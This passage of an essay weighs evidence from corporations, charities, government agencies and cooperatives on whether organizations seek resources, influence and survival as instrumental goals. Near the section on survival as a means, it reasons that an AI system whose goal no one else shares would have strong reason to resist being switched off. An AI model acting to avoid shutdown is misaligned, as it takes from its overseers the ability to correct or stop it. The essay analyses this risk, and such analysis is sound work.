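Large companies return a great deal of cash to their owners through dividends and share buybacks. The large American companies in the S&P 500 index spent $983.8 billion on buybacks and $714.6 billion on dividends in 2025, according to Watts's *Why Dividend and Capital Return Strategies Have Stood Out in 2026* (2026). The total, about $1.7 trillion, may be tens of billions too high, since S&P Global's *S&P 500 Q3 2025 Buybacks Post Modest 6.2% Gain to $249.0 Billion* puts dividends at only $664.9 billion for the year to September 2025.

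The same companies put roughly $1.3 trillion into capital spending, such as buildings and equipment, in 2025, a figure calculated from Goldman Sachs estimates in the Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs spots a troubling big tech trend* (2026). Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together accounted for 32 percent of the index's capital spending that year, and analysts expected their spending to rise 83 percent to $755 billion in 2026. Payouts in 2025 were about 30 percent larger than the index's capital spending. This comparison somewhat exaggerates how much money companies gave up, because capital spending excludes research and acquisitions, and companies also issue new shares.

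Buybacks have kept growing, reaching a record $1.10 trillion in the year to June 2026, according to Neuberger's *Equity Buybacks* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 they were 15 percent higher than a year earlier, according to *AI投资热潮未阻美股回购步伐* (2026), from the Chinese news site 金融界. But Goldman forecast in May that capital spending would rise 33 percent in 2026, to about $1.7 trillion, which would close much of the gap.

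Most of that increase comes from the five technology companies, which are building data centres for AI. Their capital spending should use up roughly all of their operating cash in 2026, and their buybacks in the first quarter were 64 percent lower than a year before. They had been returning large sums to shareholders and cut back sharply when they saw what they thought was a better use for the money. This looks like growth in pursuit of profit, though the oil companies' managers presumably thought their exploration would be profitable too. One difference is that the technology companies are also borrowing. Their combined net debt rose from $69 billion at the start of 2025 to $206 billion. Jensen considered debt a useful discipline because managers can't put off interest payments as they can dividends.

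Payouts on this scale are hard to explain if companies want resources for their own sake, but they don't show that companies are indifferent to money. An investor-owned firm exists to enrich its owners, so paying a dividend achieves its goal, much as making a paperclip achieves the goal of Bostrom's imaginary agent.

Managers may pay out cash partly because boards and investors have learned to insist on it, so payouts do not show that managers are content to run smaller companies. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, credits Jensen's work with helping to make the governance of American firms more efficient. Payouts also depend on a firm's age. According to *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts*, firms that have reached the stage at which they distribute cash dominate the stock market.

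Some companies also split themselves up. In a spin-off, a company turns a division into a separate firm and gives the shares to its existing shareholders, as the old Kellogg Company did with its cereal business. In early 2026 S&P Global confirmed a plan to do the same with its Mobility division, according to MarketBeat (2026). The shareholders still own both businesses, but the parent's managers lose control of one and get no money for it. Managers who valued size above everything else would not choose this, although they might accept it under pressure or because they own shares.

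### Does lobbying make firms too large?

Political influence could also make a company larger than its productivity warrants. Large companies lobby more, but this could be because lobbying increases their sales or because companies with high sales can afford lobbyists. In *The Effects of Firms' Lobbying on Resource Misallocation*, Huneeus and Kim (2018) tried to isolate the effect of lobbying on sales among listed American companies. They needed a factor that made lobbying more useful to a company without otherwise affecting its business, so they used politicians' moves between congressional committees.

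Each company's score is based on the share of the bills it had previously lobbied on that went to committees where its home-state politicians sit. Suppose 40 percent of a company's bills went to the Finance Committee and 10 percent to the Agriculture Committee. If a home-state senator moves from Agriculture to Finance, the company's score rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and its lobbying should become more effective. Such moves are common, since a politician has about a 30 percent chance of changing committees from one Congress to the next.

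Huneeus and Kim estimate that a 10 percent increase in lobbying raises a company's revenue by 3 percent. This seems too large. Median lobbying spending in their data is between $30,000 and $60,000 a year, depending on the industry. For a company with sales of $1 billion that spends $50,000 on lobbying, the estimate implies that another $5,000 would bring in $30 million. It would be very strange for the company not to have spent the $5,000 already.

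A likely reason for the high figure is that a senator's move affects companies in ways other than through lobbying. The senator might help a home-state employer without hearing from its lobbyists. Teso found that executives' donations respond when a politician joins a relevant committee, and Bertrand and colleagues found the same for corporate charity, so the 3 percent could include the effects of both. The result is better evidence that political connections help companies grow than of how much lobbying contributes.

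Huneeus and Kim then used an economic model to estimate the wider harm. Companies that win favours expand and use workers and machines that would produce more elsewhere. *Capital-Based Corporate Tax Benefits*, by Arayavechkit, Saffie and Shin, suggests one way this could happen. Companies that lobby pay lower tax rates, and most of the tax breaks depend on how much capital a company holds, which may encourage companies to hold too much.

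Huneeus and Kim estimated in their 2018 draft that lobbying lowers American productivity by 22 percent, but in a later version they estimated that ending it would raise productivity by only 6 percent. Choi (2021) found that lobbying could instead raise productivity by 4 to 7 percent. In Choi's model, the most productive companies may start out the most burdened by taxes and regulation, and lobbying lets them escape those burdens. So even the direction of the effect depends on what the model assumes about companies before they lobby.

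A company that grows through political favours may be larger than is good for the economy but still the right size for its owners, because the favours make the extra growth profitable. At the oil companies, by contrast, the growth came at shareholders' expense.

### Whose goal growth serves

Investor-owned firms accumulate resources when they expect to profit from them, and large firms return much of what they can't use profitably to shareholders. This supports only the weaker form of the pursuit premise, that organizations seek resources when those resources seem worth the cost. Some firms do keep growing past the point where growth is profitable, mostly when managers have a lot of cash and little supervision, but this growth doesn't satisfy the payoff premise because it is unprofitable.

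Excess growth does serve managers. They may want different things, such as a higher salary, a grander title or more posts for loyal subordinates, and a bigger company helps with all of them. Excess growth is therefore better evidence of convergence among people than among organizations. These motives don't depend on who owns an organization, so the head of a government agency could want a bigger budget for the same reasons.

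## How long organizations last and how hard they fight to survive

Managers who gain from running a bigger company also lose their jobs if it closes, so evidence about survival has the same weakness as evidence about growth. Suppose a small museum is running out of money. If a stranger leaves it a fortune, it survives without any effort by its staff or trustees. If the trustees launch an appeal because they think the town needs a museum, they are trying to save it for its mission. If the curators campaign against closure because they need their salaries, they are protecting their jobs, even though a larger museum might show the collection to more people. Instrumental convergence predicts only the trustees' appeal, but if the museum stays open, outsiders may not be able to tell which of these saved it.

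### The lifespans of listed companies

In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues studied about 26,500 listed North American companies between 1950 and 2009. They treated a company as born when it first reported sales in the Compustat database and as dead when it stopped doing so, so its years before listing don't count.

Earlier researchers had disagreed about how a company's risk of dying changes with age. Young companies could be fragile because they lack experience and connections, or safe because they haven't yet spent the money they started with. Old ones could suffer from rigid rules and outdated skills. Daepp and colleagues found that the risk hardly changed with age, although slightly fewer companies died in the first few years after listing.

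The hazard rate, $\lambda$, is the yearly risk of death for a company that is still alive. If it is the same at every age, the share of companies still alive after $t$ years, and the time it takes for half of them to die, are

$$S(t)=e^{-\lambda t}\qquad\text{and}\qquad t_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}\approx\frac{0.69}{\lambda}$$

To estimate $\lambda$, we can divide the number of deaths by the total number of years that all the companies lived, including those still alive at the end of the study. Daepp and colleagues got 0.058 this way, which means a half-life of about 12 years. Two methods that don't assume a constant risk gave half-lives between 10 and 11 years. A fourth estimate, of 7 years, is probably too low because it left out every company that outlived the study.

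With a half-life of ten years, a group of 1,000 companies would shrink to 500 after ten years, 250 after twenty and about one after a century. A company that had already lasted fifty years would be just as likely to last another ten as one that had just listed. British data fit this fairly well. At this rate, about 12 of 1,513 companies would last 70 years, and Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* reports that 19 did.

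If companies became better at protecting themselves as they gained money and connections, we might expect older ones to die less often. The flat hazard rate shows no such decline, though companies could be getting better at surviving while also becoming more rigid, with the two effects canceling out. Companies that were larger when they first reported sales did last longer, so resources may help companies survive.

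### New businesses

New businesses close sooner. According to Axios (2025), 51.6 percent of American businesses that opened in the year to March 2019 were still open five years later. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2024) reports that 34.7 percent of those that opened in 2013 lasted ten years. These figures count establishments, or single places of business, so a shop closed by a surviving chain counts as a closure.

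If businesses closed at a constant rate and 51.6 percent survived five years, only 27 percent would survive ten. The observed five-year and ten-year survival rates describe businesses that opened in different years, but they suggest that the risk of closing falls with age. *The risk of death in newborn businesses during the first years in market* (Prieto, Sarabia and Calderín-Ojeda, 2020) found that the risk fell over the first five years, except during the opening months in some years. The survivors may have learned how to run a business, or the weakest businesses may have closed first.

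A shopkeeper may close to retire or take a better job, so a closure does not always mean that the owner tried to keep going and failed.

### Being bought

Mergers and acquisitions caused 45 percent of the company deaths in the study by Daepp and colleagues, while bankruptcy and liquidation together caused 8 percent. Another 28 percent had the cause "other", and some of these may also have been failures. An acquired company often continues in some form inside the buyer, but no longer as a separate organization.

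American companies that are bought usually agree to it. A merger normally needs the approval of the target's board, and although a buyer can go straight to the shareholders instead, most don't. Buyers usually pay well above the market price because shareholders would otherwise have little reason to sell.

Twitter's board first resisted a takeover and then agreed to one. In April 2022 it adopted a "poison pill", a scheme that would have let other shareholders buy new shares at a discount if Elon Musk built up a large stake without the board's approval. Ten days later it accepted his offer of $54.20 a share, 38 percent above the share price before he disclosed his stake. When he tried to back out that summer, Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase. He completed it in October and later merged Twitter into another of his companies.

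The company's lawsuit to bring about its own end makes sense if survival is only a means of enriching shareholders. An organization that valued survival for its own sake would not sue for this, especially when the money goes to its shareholders. If a company is worth $1 billion and a buyer offers $1.3 billion, staying independent is worthwhile only if the board expects to add more than $300 million to the company's value. Even the poison pill fits this explanation, since resisting a first offer can bring a better one.

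Managers may feel differently, and Marris expected them to fear takeovers. Many executives have contracts that pay them a large sum if they lose their jobs in a takeover, which gives them less reason to resist. Directors also know that shareholders can replace them. Companies' willingness to be bought may therefore be better evidence of who controls them than of what they would do if left to themselves.

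### A charity that found another disease

Charities have no shareholders to pay. President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, now the March of Dimes, in 1938 to fight polio, and it funded Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) describes how the foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, prepared for success. In 1951 he compared himself to the head of General Motors and said "my automobile is going to be declared obsolete". He recruited an administrator, Melvin Glasser, to worry about the foundation's future.

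The foundation's leaders looked for a disease that suited the organization. Glasser commissioned surveys of the public and the volunteers, then drew up 28 criteria for a new cause. One was that the problem should threaten people of every class and region, so that the foundation could keep collecting small gifts from millions of people. O'Connor objected to working on old age partly because he thought it wouldn't interest the local chapters. Mental illness was unattractive partly because it would have given the volunteers too little to do. In 1958, three years after the vaccine proved effective, O'Connor announced that the foundation would add arthritis and birth defects to its work on polio.

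O'Connor argued that it would be "a criminal disservice to the American people" to give up so much experience, talent and scientific knowledge. That was a good instrumental reason to continue if the foundation's final goal was better health in general, but a poor one if the goal was to defeat polio. The foundation's later choices fit the broader goal better. In 1960, short of money, it stopped paying for polio patients' care, which he had promised to continue. The same year, he told chapters to send a quarter of their net campaign income to a new medical research fund.

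Protecting jobs can't be the whole explanation, because the foundation had more than 80,000 volunteers. The sociologist David Sills studied them in *The Volunteers* (1957), before O'Connor announced the new mission. Engage's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* says the foundation had to consider what would happen to their energy once the job was done. Headquarters merged chapters to save money, and an unexpected number of volunteers left. Donations fell for ten years from a peak of more than $64 million in 1954, and began to recover only after the foundation had dropped its work on arthritis and concentrated on birth defects. The leaders persisted through all of this, so they were clearly trying to keep the organization going, whether for public health or out of attachment to it.

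Another charity, the Arthritis and Rheumatism Foundation, had twice suggested a merger during these years. Its national officials agreed to one, but its chapters voted to stay independent, citing differences in structure and methods. Unlike shareholders, who receive money for their shares when they approve a merger, the chapters would have received nothing for giving up their independence.

### A foundation that closed

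The businessman Chuck Feeney founded the Atlantic Philanthropies in 1982. Twenty years later, he and the board decided to commit the foundation's whole endowment, nearly $4 billion, by 2016 and to close by 2020. Feeney thought rich people should give their money away while they were alive, and that it would do more good if they didn't wait. He signed the dissolution papers in 2020, by which time the foundation had given away more than $8 billion, according to Oechsli (2020), *The Atlantic Philanthropies Signs Off*.

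The decision made little difference at first. Lurie (2020), in *Operating for Limited Life*, reports that the number of employees kept rising, to a peak of 124 between 2007 and 2011, and that the foundation sometimes behaved as if it would last forever. In 2012 it introduced a severance plan that paid people more the longer they had worked there. Senior managers got at least a year's pay, and employees who left within three months of their planned date still got the full amount. In a confidential survey, staff overwhelmingly called the plan generous and fair.

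Atlantic therefore paid its employees so that their interests would not depend on its survival. It also arranged for others to continue its work, and its largest expense in doing so was more than $740 million for a fellowship programme that would outlast it.

Atlantic was rich enough to continue indefinitely, so its closure is good evidence that an organization need not value survival for its own sake. It is weaker evidence about organizations in general because Feeney wanted to spend the money during his lifetime, and staying open would have defeated that goal. He also had unusual influence as the founder and donor. A better contrast with the March of Dimes would be a foundation that had no such deadline and closed because its work was finished.

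### Are government agencies immortal?

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the American federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973. Only 27 of the 1923 agencies, about 15 percent, had disappeared. He concluded that agencies were very durable, though not quite immortal.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, points out that this comparison misses every agency that Congress or a president created after 1923 and abolished before 1973. It also covers only agencies inside executive departments, which may be safer than independent ones. Lewis followed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 of them had ended by 1997. That is 59 percent, though his article gives the figure as 62 percent.

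Agencies can be roughly compared with businesses by assuming that their risk of termination is the same every year. The agencies Lewis studied existed for a combined 6,550 years, so 251 terminations imply a yearly risk of about 3.8 percent.

| Group | Yearly risk of ending | Half-life at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| New American establishments, first five years | 13% | 5 years |
| Listed North American companies, 1950–2009 | 5.8% | 12 years |
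| Federal agencies created 1946–1997 | 3.8% | 18 years |
| Kaufman's agencies, 1923–1973 | 0.3% | More than 200 years |

The true figure for all agencies probably lies between the last two rows, since Kaufman's method favours durable agencies and Lewis's data leave out those founded before 1946, some of which have lasted a very long time. Lewis also counts an agency as dead if its name, location and functions all change, even if some of its work goes on. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it gave the remaining duties to a new board in the Department of Transportation.

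Politics seems to matter a great deal. An agency's risk of being abolished was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. It was about twice as high when a single party held Congress and the White House as when control was divided. James, Petrovsky and colleagues found that British ministers between 1989 and 2012 also tended to abolish executive agencies that earlier ministers had created, while agencies that missed their performance targets were at no greater risk.

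An agency in this position has a good instrumental reason to cultivate political allies, and selection could favour agencies that have allies even if none sought them in order to survive. But an agency's survival is weak evidence that it tried to survive. The politicians who created it often defend it themselves, and *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) adds that closing an agency is costly and irreversible, so even disappointed politicians have a reason to wait.

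### The closure of USAID

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) was 63 years old when President Trump froze foreign aid in January 2025. By March the government had eliminated about 5,200 of USAID's 6,200 programmes, according to ABC News' *Secretary of State Rubio says purge of USAID programs complete*. The State Department then told Congress that it would absorb the agency and dismiss "substantially all" of the remaining staff, as Bloomberg Government's *US Aid Agency Set to Merge With State Department on July 1* (2025) reported. USAID stopped running aid programmes on July 1.

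Lewis's results suggest that an agency is in most danger when one party fully controlled the government at its founding and the other party fully controls it now. USAID began in 1961 under a Democratic president and Congress, and it ended under a Republican president and Congress despite its age and its budget of tens of billions of dollars.

USAID could hardly resist, because the people in charge of it were closing it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio was its acting head until August 2025, when he handed the job to the president's budget director, Russ Vought, to complete what he called the "close out". Staff unions sued, as did organizations that depended on the agency's grants. They may have cared about its mission as well as their own income, and we can't tell from the lawsuits alone which mattered more. *Former USAID head grieves its closure while hoping for its future* (Tanis, 2026) reports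 that Samantha Power, who had led USAID under President Biden, was still hoping for its future a year later, although she no longer had a job there to protect.

### Survival as a means

The evidence fits survival as an instrumental goal better than as a final one. Twitter and Atlantic both gave up their existence when doing so served the aims of their owners or founder. Bostrom qualifies his claim about self-preservation by noting that software may not need to save any one copy of itself, which helps explain why giving up existence can be reasonable. Shareholders can invest the proceeds of a sale elsewhere, and a foundation's grantees can carry on its work.

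Resistance seems to depend heavily on whether anyone compensates the people who stand to lose. Takeovers often reward shareholders and executives, and Atlantic paid its staff, but nobody offered the arthritis charity's chapters or USAID's employees anything comparable. Members' own interests may therefore explain much of what looks like an organization's struggle to survive, as with excess growth.

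An AI system would have no staff with jobs to protect, which removes one cause of resistance. But if nobody else shared its final goal, nobody would pursue that goal after it was gone, so it would have a stronger instrumental reason to survive than Twitter had. That companies are willing to be bought is therefore little reassurance that such a system would let people switch it off.

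## Cooperatives, mutuals and state-owned enterprises

Most of the companies in studies of lobbying and growth are investor-owned, so they share a final goal. Cooperatives, mutuals and state-owned enterprises do much of the same work for other kinds of owners, so they are a first test of the diversity premise.

### How ownership changes the goal

*Ownership and Organizational Form* (Hansmann 2006) defines a firm's owners as the people who have both the right to control it and the right to its net earnings. Owners nearly always also supply the firm with capital, labour or materials, or buy from it.

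Early American life insurance shows why a firm's ownership matters. Customers paid premiums for decades in return for a promise to pay their families later. Investors who owned an insurer could gamble with the premiums or pay them out as dividends, and the policyholders would bear most of the loss if the money ran out. Mutuals belonged to their policyholders, who had no reason to cheat themselves, so only mutuals could sell such policies until states began regulating insurers' reserves in the mid-19th century.

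Hansmann also describes the investor-owned firm as a kind of cooperative whose members supply capital. On this view, all owned firms exist to benefit their owners and differ in who those owners are. Investors who own a dairy want it to buy milk cheaply, while farmers who own one want it to pay them well for their milk. These goals conflict, but both are about money, so the goals of owned firms vary less than the word "cooperative" may suggest.

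### A firm that maximizes income per worker

In *The Firm in Illyria* (1958), the economist Benjamin Ward modelled a worker-owned firm whose members share the net income equally and try to make each share as large as possible. An investor-owned firm hires another worker whenever that worker would add more to revenue than their wage. Ward's firm admits another member only if the newcomer would add more than the average share, because a smaller contribution would lower everyone's share.

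Suppose a furniture workshop with $E$ workers has revenue of $200E-E^2$ thousand dollars a year, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Rent and machinery cost $1.6 million a year, and the going wage is $80,000.

| | Investor-owned firm | Worker cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Best number of workers | 60 | 40 |
| Revenue | $8.4 million | $6.4 million |
| Rent and machinery | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
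| Wages | $4.8 million | None |
| Left for the owners | $2.0 million | $4.8 million |
| Income per worker | $80,000 | $120,000 |

A 41st worker would add about $119,000 to revenue. The investors would pay $80,000 for that, but the cooperative's members would each earn slightly less, because they would share income equally with the newcomer. If furniture prices rose by 10 percent, the investor-owned firm would expand to 64 workers and the cooperative would shrink to 38. In this model, the only reason to have many members is to spread the cost of rent and machinery, and that cost matters less when prices are high.

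Growing beyond a certain size works against this goal. The firm's members still want money, but each would get less of it in a larger organization.

### What worker cooperatives do

Worker cooperatives aren't especially small in practice. Italy has many of them, with about 442,000 workers in 2021, according to *Buying Out the Means of Production* (Benveniste, 2025). *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms* (Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi, 2006) compared Italian cooperatives with investor-owned firms from 1982 to 1994. In 1994, the median cooperative in the sample had 153 workers and the median investor-owned firm had 72.

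This doesn't refute Ward, because his model compares firms that are otherwise identical. The Italian cooperatives were more often in construction and retail, and the investor-owned firms in manufacturing. Pérotin's *The Performance of Workers' Cooperatives* reports that cooperatives are also larger on average in France and Uruguay. But it takes several people to start one, and all three countries set a legal minimum size, so the very smallest businesses can't be cooperatives.

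Benveniste (2026), a more recent version of the Italian buyout study, comes closer to the comparison in the model. It matched firms bought by their employees, usually when the business was in trouble, with similar firms that restructured in the same year under conventional owners. Employment in the buyouts was about 36 percent lower after a year, probably because many workers preferred to leave rather than put their unemployment benefits into the new firm. The buyouts then hired heavily, and from the second year there was no detectable gap. Members who cared only about income per head would have had less reason to hire.

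Plywood cooperatives in Washington State raised output when prices rose, although Ward's model implies that they would cut it. Craig and Pencavel studied 11 cooperatives, 21 unionized mills and 9 non-union mills between 1968 and 1986. When the price of plywood rose by 10 percent, hourly pay in the cooperatives rose by about 9 percent and employment hardly changed. In the unionized mills, pay rose by about 2 percent and employment by 7 percent. Output rose about half as much in the cooperatives as in the unionized mills.

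The pattern is much the same in other countries. Pencavel and colleagues found that Italian cooperatives had more variable pay and steadier employment than investor-owned firms. Burdín and Dean (2009) used social security records covering every registered worker cooperative in Uruguay. Pérotin reports that they found members' pay responded more to prices than pay in conventional firms, while the number of jobs responded less. Members seem to want secure jobs as well as high incomes. This is good evidence for the diversity premise, because the difference in goals appears in decisions about pay and layoffs, not only in the founding documents.

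A cooperative whose members want secure jobs has a reason to accumulate resources. Pérotin describes Cecilia Navarra's research on 60 cooperatives in the Italian province of Ravenna, which kept considerably more of their profits than the law required. Navarra argues that the reserves are a form of collective insurance. In a bad year, the members can draw on them instead of cutting jobs or pay.

Firms with different final goals hold reserves for the same reason, which makes this one of the clearest cases of convergence among organizations. But Italy also exempts cooperatives' retained profits from tax, which would encourage them to save even if they weren't worried about jobs.

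### Mondragon's members and employees

The result of Ward's model changes if the cooperative can hire people who aren't members. Suppose 20 of the workshop's 40 members retire and the others replace them with employees at $80,000 each. The remaining 20 members now earn $160,000 each. Hiring another 20 employees would raise their income to $180,000 each. The workshop would then have 60 workers, as many as the investor-owned firm, because the members gain from every employee who brings in more than the wage.

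Economists call this process degeneration. It gives cooperatives a strong reason to expand, but only by making their members more like investors.

The Mondragon group in the Basque Country has some features of this process. Its stated mission includes creating jobs, and according to its *Annual Report 2025*, it had 71,415 workers and sales of €11.3 billion that year. Of its 26,975 industrial workers, 9,708 were at plants outside Spain. *What Do Mondragon Coopitalist Multinationals Look Like* (Errasti, Bretos and Etxezarreta, 2016) reports that the group's cooperatives controlled 122 foreign subsidiaries in 2013, and that none of the workers at those subsidiaries were members.

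Members and non-member employees fare differently when business is bad. After the 2008 financial crisis, Mondragon cut 10,000 jobs and laid off non-members on a large scale, according to Pérotin. Members normally have complete job security, and the group moves them between cooperatives if necessary, though some took pay cuts. Alves, Burdin and Dean also found in *Workplace democracy and job flows* that members of Uruguayan cooperatives had very stable jobs, while hired workers came and went.

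Mondragon's foreign expansion may therefore serve its members' security. Errasti and colleagues cite research showing that cooperatives with foreign plants generally created more Basque jobs than those without, though successful cooperatives may simply have been more likely to expand abroad. Errasti, Bretos and colleagues (2018) give a less favourable account, in which managers gained control at the workers' expense and the cooperatives reinterpreted their values in terms of efficiency. If this account is right, some of the growth may reflect managers' ambitions.

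A cooperative can grow without relying on non-member workers. The Spanish supermarket chain Consum added 1,162 jobs in 2025, and 93.8 percent of its 23,031 workers were members, according to Diari València's *Consum Closes 2025 with 9.7% Revenue Increase and 122 Million Profit*. French law weakens cooperatives' incentive to replace members with non-members by requiring them to share the workers' part of the profits with both groups on the same terms.

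Mondragon's oldest cooperative, the appliance maker Fagor, had 18 plants in six countries when it collapsed in 2013. GEO's *Major Mondragon Co-operative Faltering* reports that Fagor said it needed €170 million to restructure. The group's General Council refused and called the plan "not viable". We would expect this refusal if the group valued a cooperative as a means of providing jobs, since the money could protect more jobs elsewhere. But a council that cared only about profit might also have refused.

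### Tax breaks and membership rules

Cooperatives have long sought political influence. Italian cooperatives formed a confederation in 1886 whose main function was to pressure the government. Pencavel and colleagues report that it won exemptions from certain taxes and preferential access to public works contracts.

American credit unions offer a closer comparison with investor-owned firms, because they take deposits and make loans much as banks do. Their customers own them, and they pay no federal income tax. Federal law used to require a credit union's members to share a "common bond", such as the same employer. In 1982 the regulator began letting one credit union serve workers from several unrelated employers. Banks later sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them in February 1998.

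Credit unions mobilized their members, and by August Congress had changed the law to allow what the court had forbidden. The House passed its version 411 to 8 and the Senate 92 to 6. The campaign was a fast response to an immediate threat, which suggests calculation. But it isn't clear whose goal the wider membership served. A larger credit union may offer existing members cheaper loans, but it also gives its managers a bigger organization to run.

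According to OpenSecrets, the Credit Union National Association's PAC gave candidates about $2.5 million in the 2012 elections, and the American Bankers Association's PAC gave about $2.7 million. Banks had more than ten times the credit unions' assets, so by this measure credit unions were more politically active for their size. The comparison overstates the difference, however, because many banks also have their own PACs and lobbyists. A fairer test would match individual credit unions with banks of similar size, but most small institutions of both kinds leave politics to their associations.

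Rural electric cooperatives are owned by their customers and mostly serve places where investor-owned utilities saw too little profit to build lines. Their national association usually reports a few million dollars a year in federal lobbying. The association of investor-owned utilities reports several times as much, but its members serve roughly five times as many customers, so the two associations' spending per customer is fairly similar. Large investor-owned utilities also lobby heavily themselves. Southern Company alone has often spent more than $10 million a year.

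Electric cooperatives, like credit unions, lobby to protect their federal tax exemption. To keep it, they must get at least 85 percent of their income from members. As a side effect, a 2017 tax law counted government grants, such as disaster aid, as non-member income. A cooperative could therefore lose its exemption by accepting money to repair storm damage. The cooperatives lobbied for a correction, and Congress passed one in 2019.

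Lobbying for lower taxes serves an electric cooperative's members, because taxes would raise their electricity prices. Investors also want lower taxes, because taxes reduce their dividends. The convergence is real but unsurprising, since almost any owner gains from a tax break. Member control is also often weak, with turnout below 10 percent in many electric cooperatives' board elections, so the lobbying may partly reflect what managers want.

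### Members who sell their mutual

Bostrom lists keeping one's final goals as an instrumental goal, but some mutuals have given theirs up. Between 1989 and 2000, ten British building societies, which take savings and lend for house purchases, became or joined shareholder-owned banks. Their members voted for this, usually in return for free shares or cash. By the end of 2008, none of the ten was still an independent company, and the government had nationalized Northern Rock and part of Bradford & Bingley.

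The members may not have changed their own goals. If a saver expects to gain £40 a year from a mutual's slightly better interest rates, a windfall of £1,000 equals 25 years of that benefit. The organization's goal changed because it had only been a means to the members' goals. People who would have joined later lost the better rates but had no vote.

Competition can also make ownership less useful to members. Hansmann explains that brokers used to own stock exchanges collectively because an exchange with little competition could otherwise have overcharged them. New trading technology gave brokers alternatives, and many exchanges converted to investor ownership. MasterCard, which had belonged to the banks that issued its cards, sold shares to the public in 2006 under the threat of antitrust action.

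Other organizations have taken precautions against such a change. From late 1997 the Nationwide Building Society made new members agree to give any windfall to charity, so they had no reason to join in the hope of a conversion. Many French and Italian worker cooperatives have an "asset lock", which prevents members from dividing the collective capital among themselves even if they close the business. What is left goes to another cooperative or a charity. These rules closely resemble the goal preservation that Bostrom describes. But people adopted them because they expected future members to want something different, a problem that a single agent with stable goals would not have.

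### State ownership and the soft budget constraint

A state-owned enterprise may exist to provide jobs, cheap electricity or a service that no private firm would offer. It may also expect the government to cover its losses, which the Hungarian economist János Kornai called a soft budget constraint. A firm under a hard constraint has to close if it keeps spending more than it earns, while a firm under a soft one can expect subsidies, tax relief, easy loans or higher official prices. The expectation matters as much as the money because it affects the firm's decisions long before there is a loss.

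Suppose a state-owned steel mill could spend $100 million on a new furnace that has a 40 percent chance of bringing in $180 million and a 60 percent chance of bringing in $30 million. On average the furnace would bring in $90 million, a loss of $10 million, so a firm under a hard budget constraint should not build it. But if the mill expects the state to cover the $70 million loss in the bad case, it has a 40 percent chance of gaining $80 million and no risk of a loss. It should then build the furnace, and perhaps others on the same terms.

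Kornai used this reasoning to explain why socialist firms always seemed to want more investment. The soft budget constraint also gives an enterprise a strong reason to seek influence, since keeping the ministry's goodwill may do more for its survival than cutting costs. The mill's managers would have this reason whether they cared about steel, jobs or their own careers. However, the constraint is soft because of the firm's relationship with the state, so it can explain growth and lobbying among state-owned firms, but it doesn't show that other organizations would behave the same way.

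### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Before 2008, the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were owned by shareholders, although Congress had created them to support housing. They bought mortgages from lenders, and they could borrow cheaply because investors assumed that the government would rescue them if necessary. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that this assumed backing and their other privileges were worth about $10.6 billion in 2000, and that shareholders kept nearly $4 billion of it. Every mortgage they bought with cheap debt could add to profit, and their mortgage holdings grew more than tenfold between 1990 and 2003.

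Both companies worked to protect the arrangement. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, reported that they spent $164 million on lobbying between 1999 and 2008. In 2005, Freddie Mac secretly paid a consulting firm $2 million to campaign against a Senate bill that would have limited the companies' holdings and given their regulator more power. The full Senate never voted on the bill.

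This comes closer than most corporate lobbying to resisting an overseer, though limits on the two companies' holdings would also have cost their shareholders a lot of money. The companies are weak evidence of convergence across goals because, although their public mission was real, they grew and lobbied as we would expect of investor-owned firms with an unusually valuable privilege.

In September 2008 the US government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and their regulator ordered them to stop all lobbying immediately. They complied, even though they were still large and Congress still had power over their future, so influence would have remained useful to them. Changing who controlled the companies was enough to end their lobbying, at least when the new controller forbade it.

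### Vattenfall

Vattenfall, an energy company wholly owned by the Swedish state, behaves much like an investor-owned multinational. In 2009 it agreed to buy the Dutch utility Nuon for about €8.5 billion. European electricity demand and prices then fell, and in 2013 Vattenfall wrote off about SEK 30 billion, partly on the businesses it had bought. State ownership protected Vattenfall from takeover, so its managers had less to fear from a bad acquisition than the managers in Marris's model.

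Vattenfall has also put pressure on foreign governments. In 2009 it brought an international arbitration claim against Germany over environmental conditions on a coal plant in Hamburg, then dropped the case after the city relaxed the conditions. It brought another claim in 2012 over Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power. In 2021 Germany settled with several utilities, paying Vattenfall about €1.4 billion.

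Sweden's parliament has instructed state-owned Vattenfall to earn a market rate of return, which is largely the same final goal that private investors would give it. Vattenfall's behaviour is therefore little better as evidence for the pursuit premise than that of an investor-owned utility.

### Do the goals differ enough?

Worker cooperatives provide the best evidence of instrumental convergence in this group. They give up some income to keep jobs, which a firm that sought only profit would not do, yet many build up reserves and some seek political favours. The evidence on growth is more mixed. Members with secure jobs have limited reason to admit more members, and they have the strongest incentive to expand when they can hire people who don't share in the profits.

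Credit unions and electric cooperatives provide better evidence about influence-seeking, because the customers who own them want cheap services, while investors want dividends. But customers, workers and investors all want a material benefit for themselves, which money helps them get. The similar behaviour of the organizations they own therefore supports convergence only across a fairly narrow range of final goals, and shared laws and competition could explain part of the similarity. A harder test would use organizations whose purpose is to benefit somebody else.

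## Public agencies and nonprofits

Government agencies and nonprofits exist mainly to benefit people who don't own them. A nonprofit may take in more than it spends, but it can't pay the surplus out as profit. Most American charities and more than half of American hospitals are nonprofits, and OpenAI began as one. If agencies and nonprofits seek money and influence as companies do, they can't be doing it to pay dividends, though the people who run them and the politicians who fund them may still gain.

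### Why an agency might grow too large

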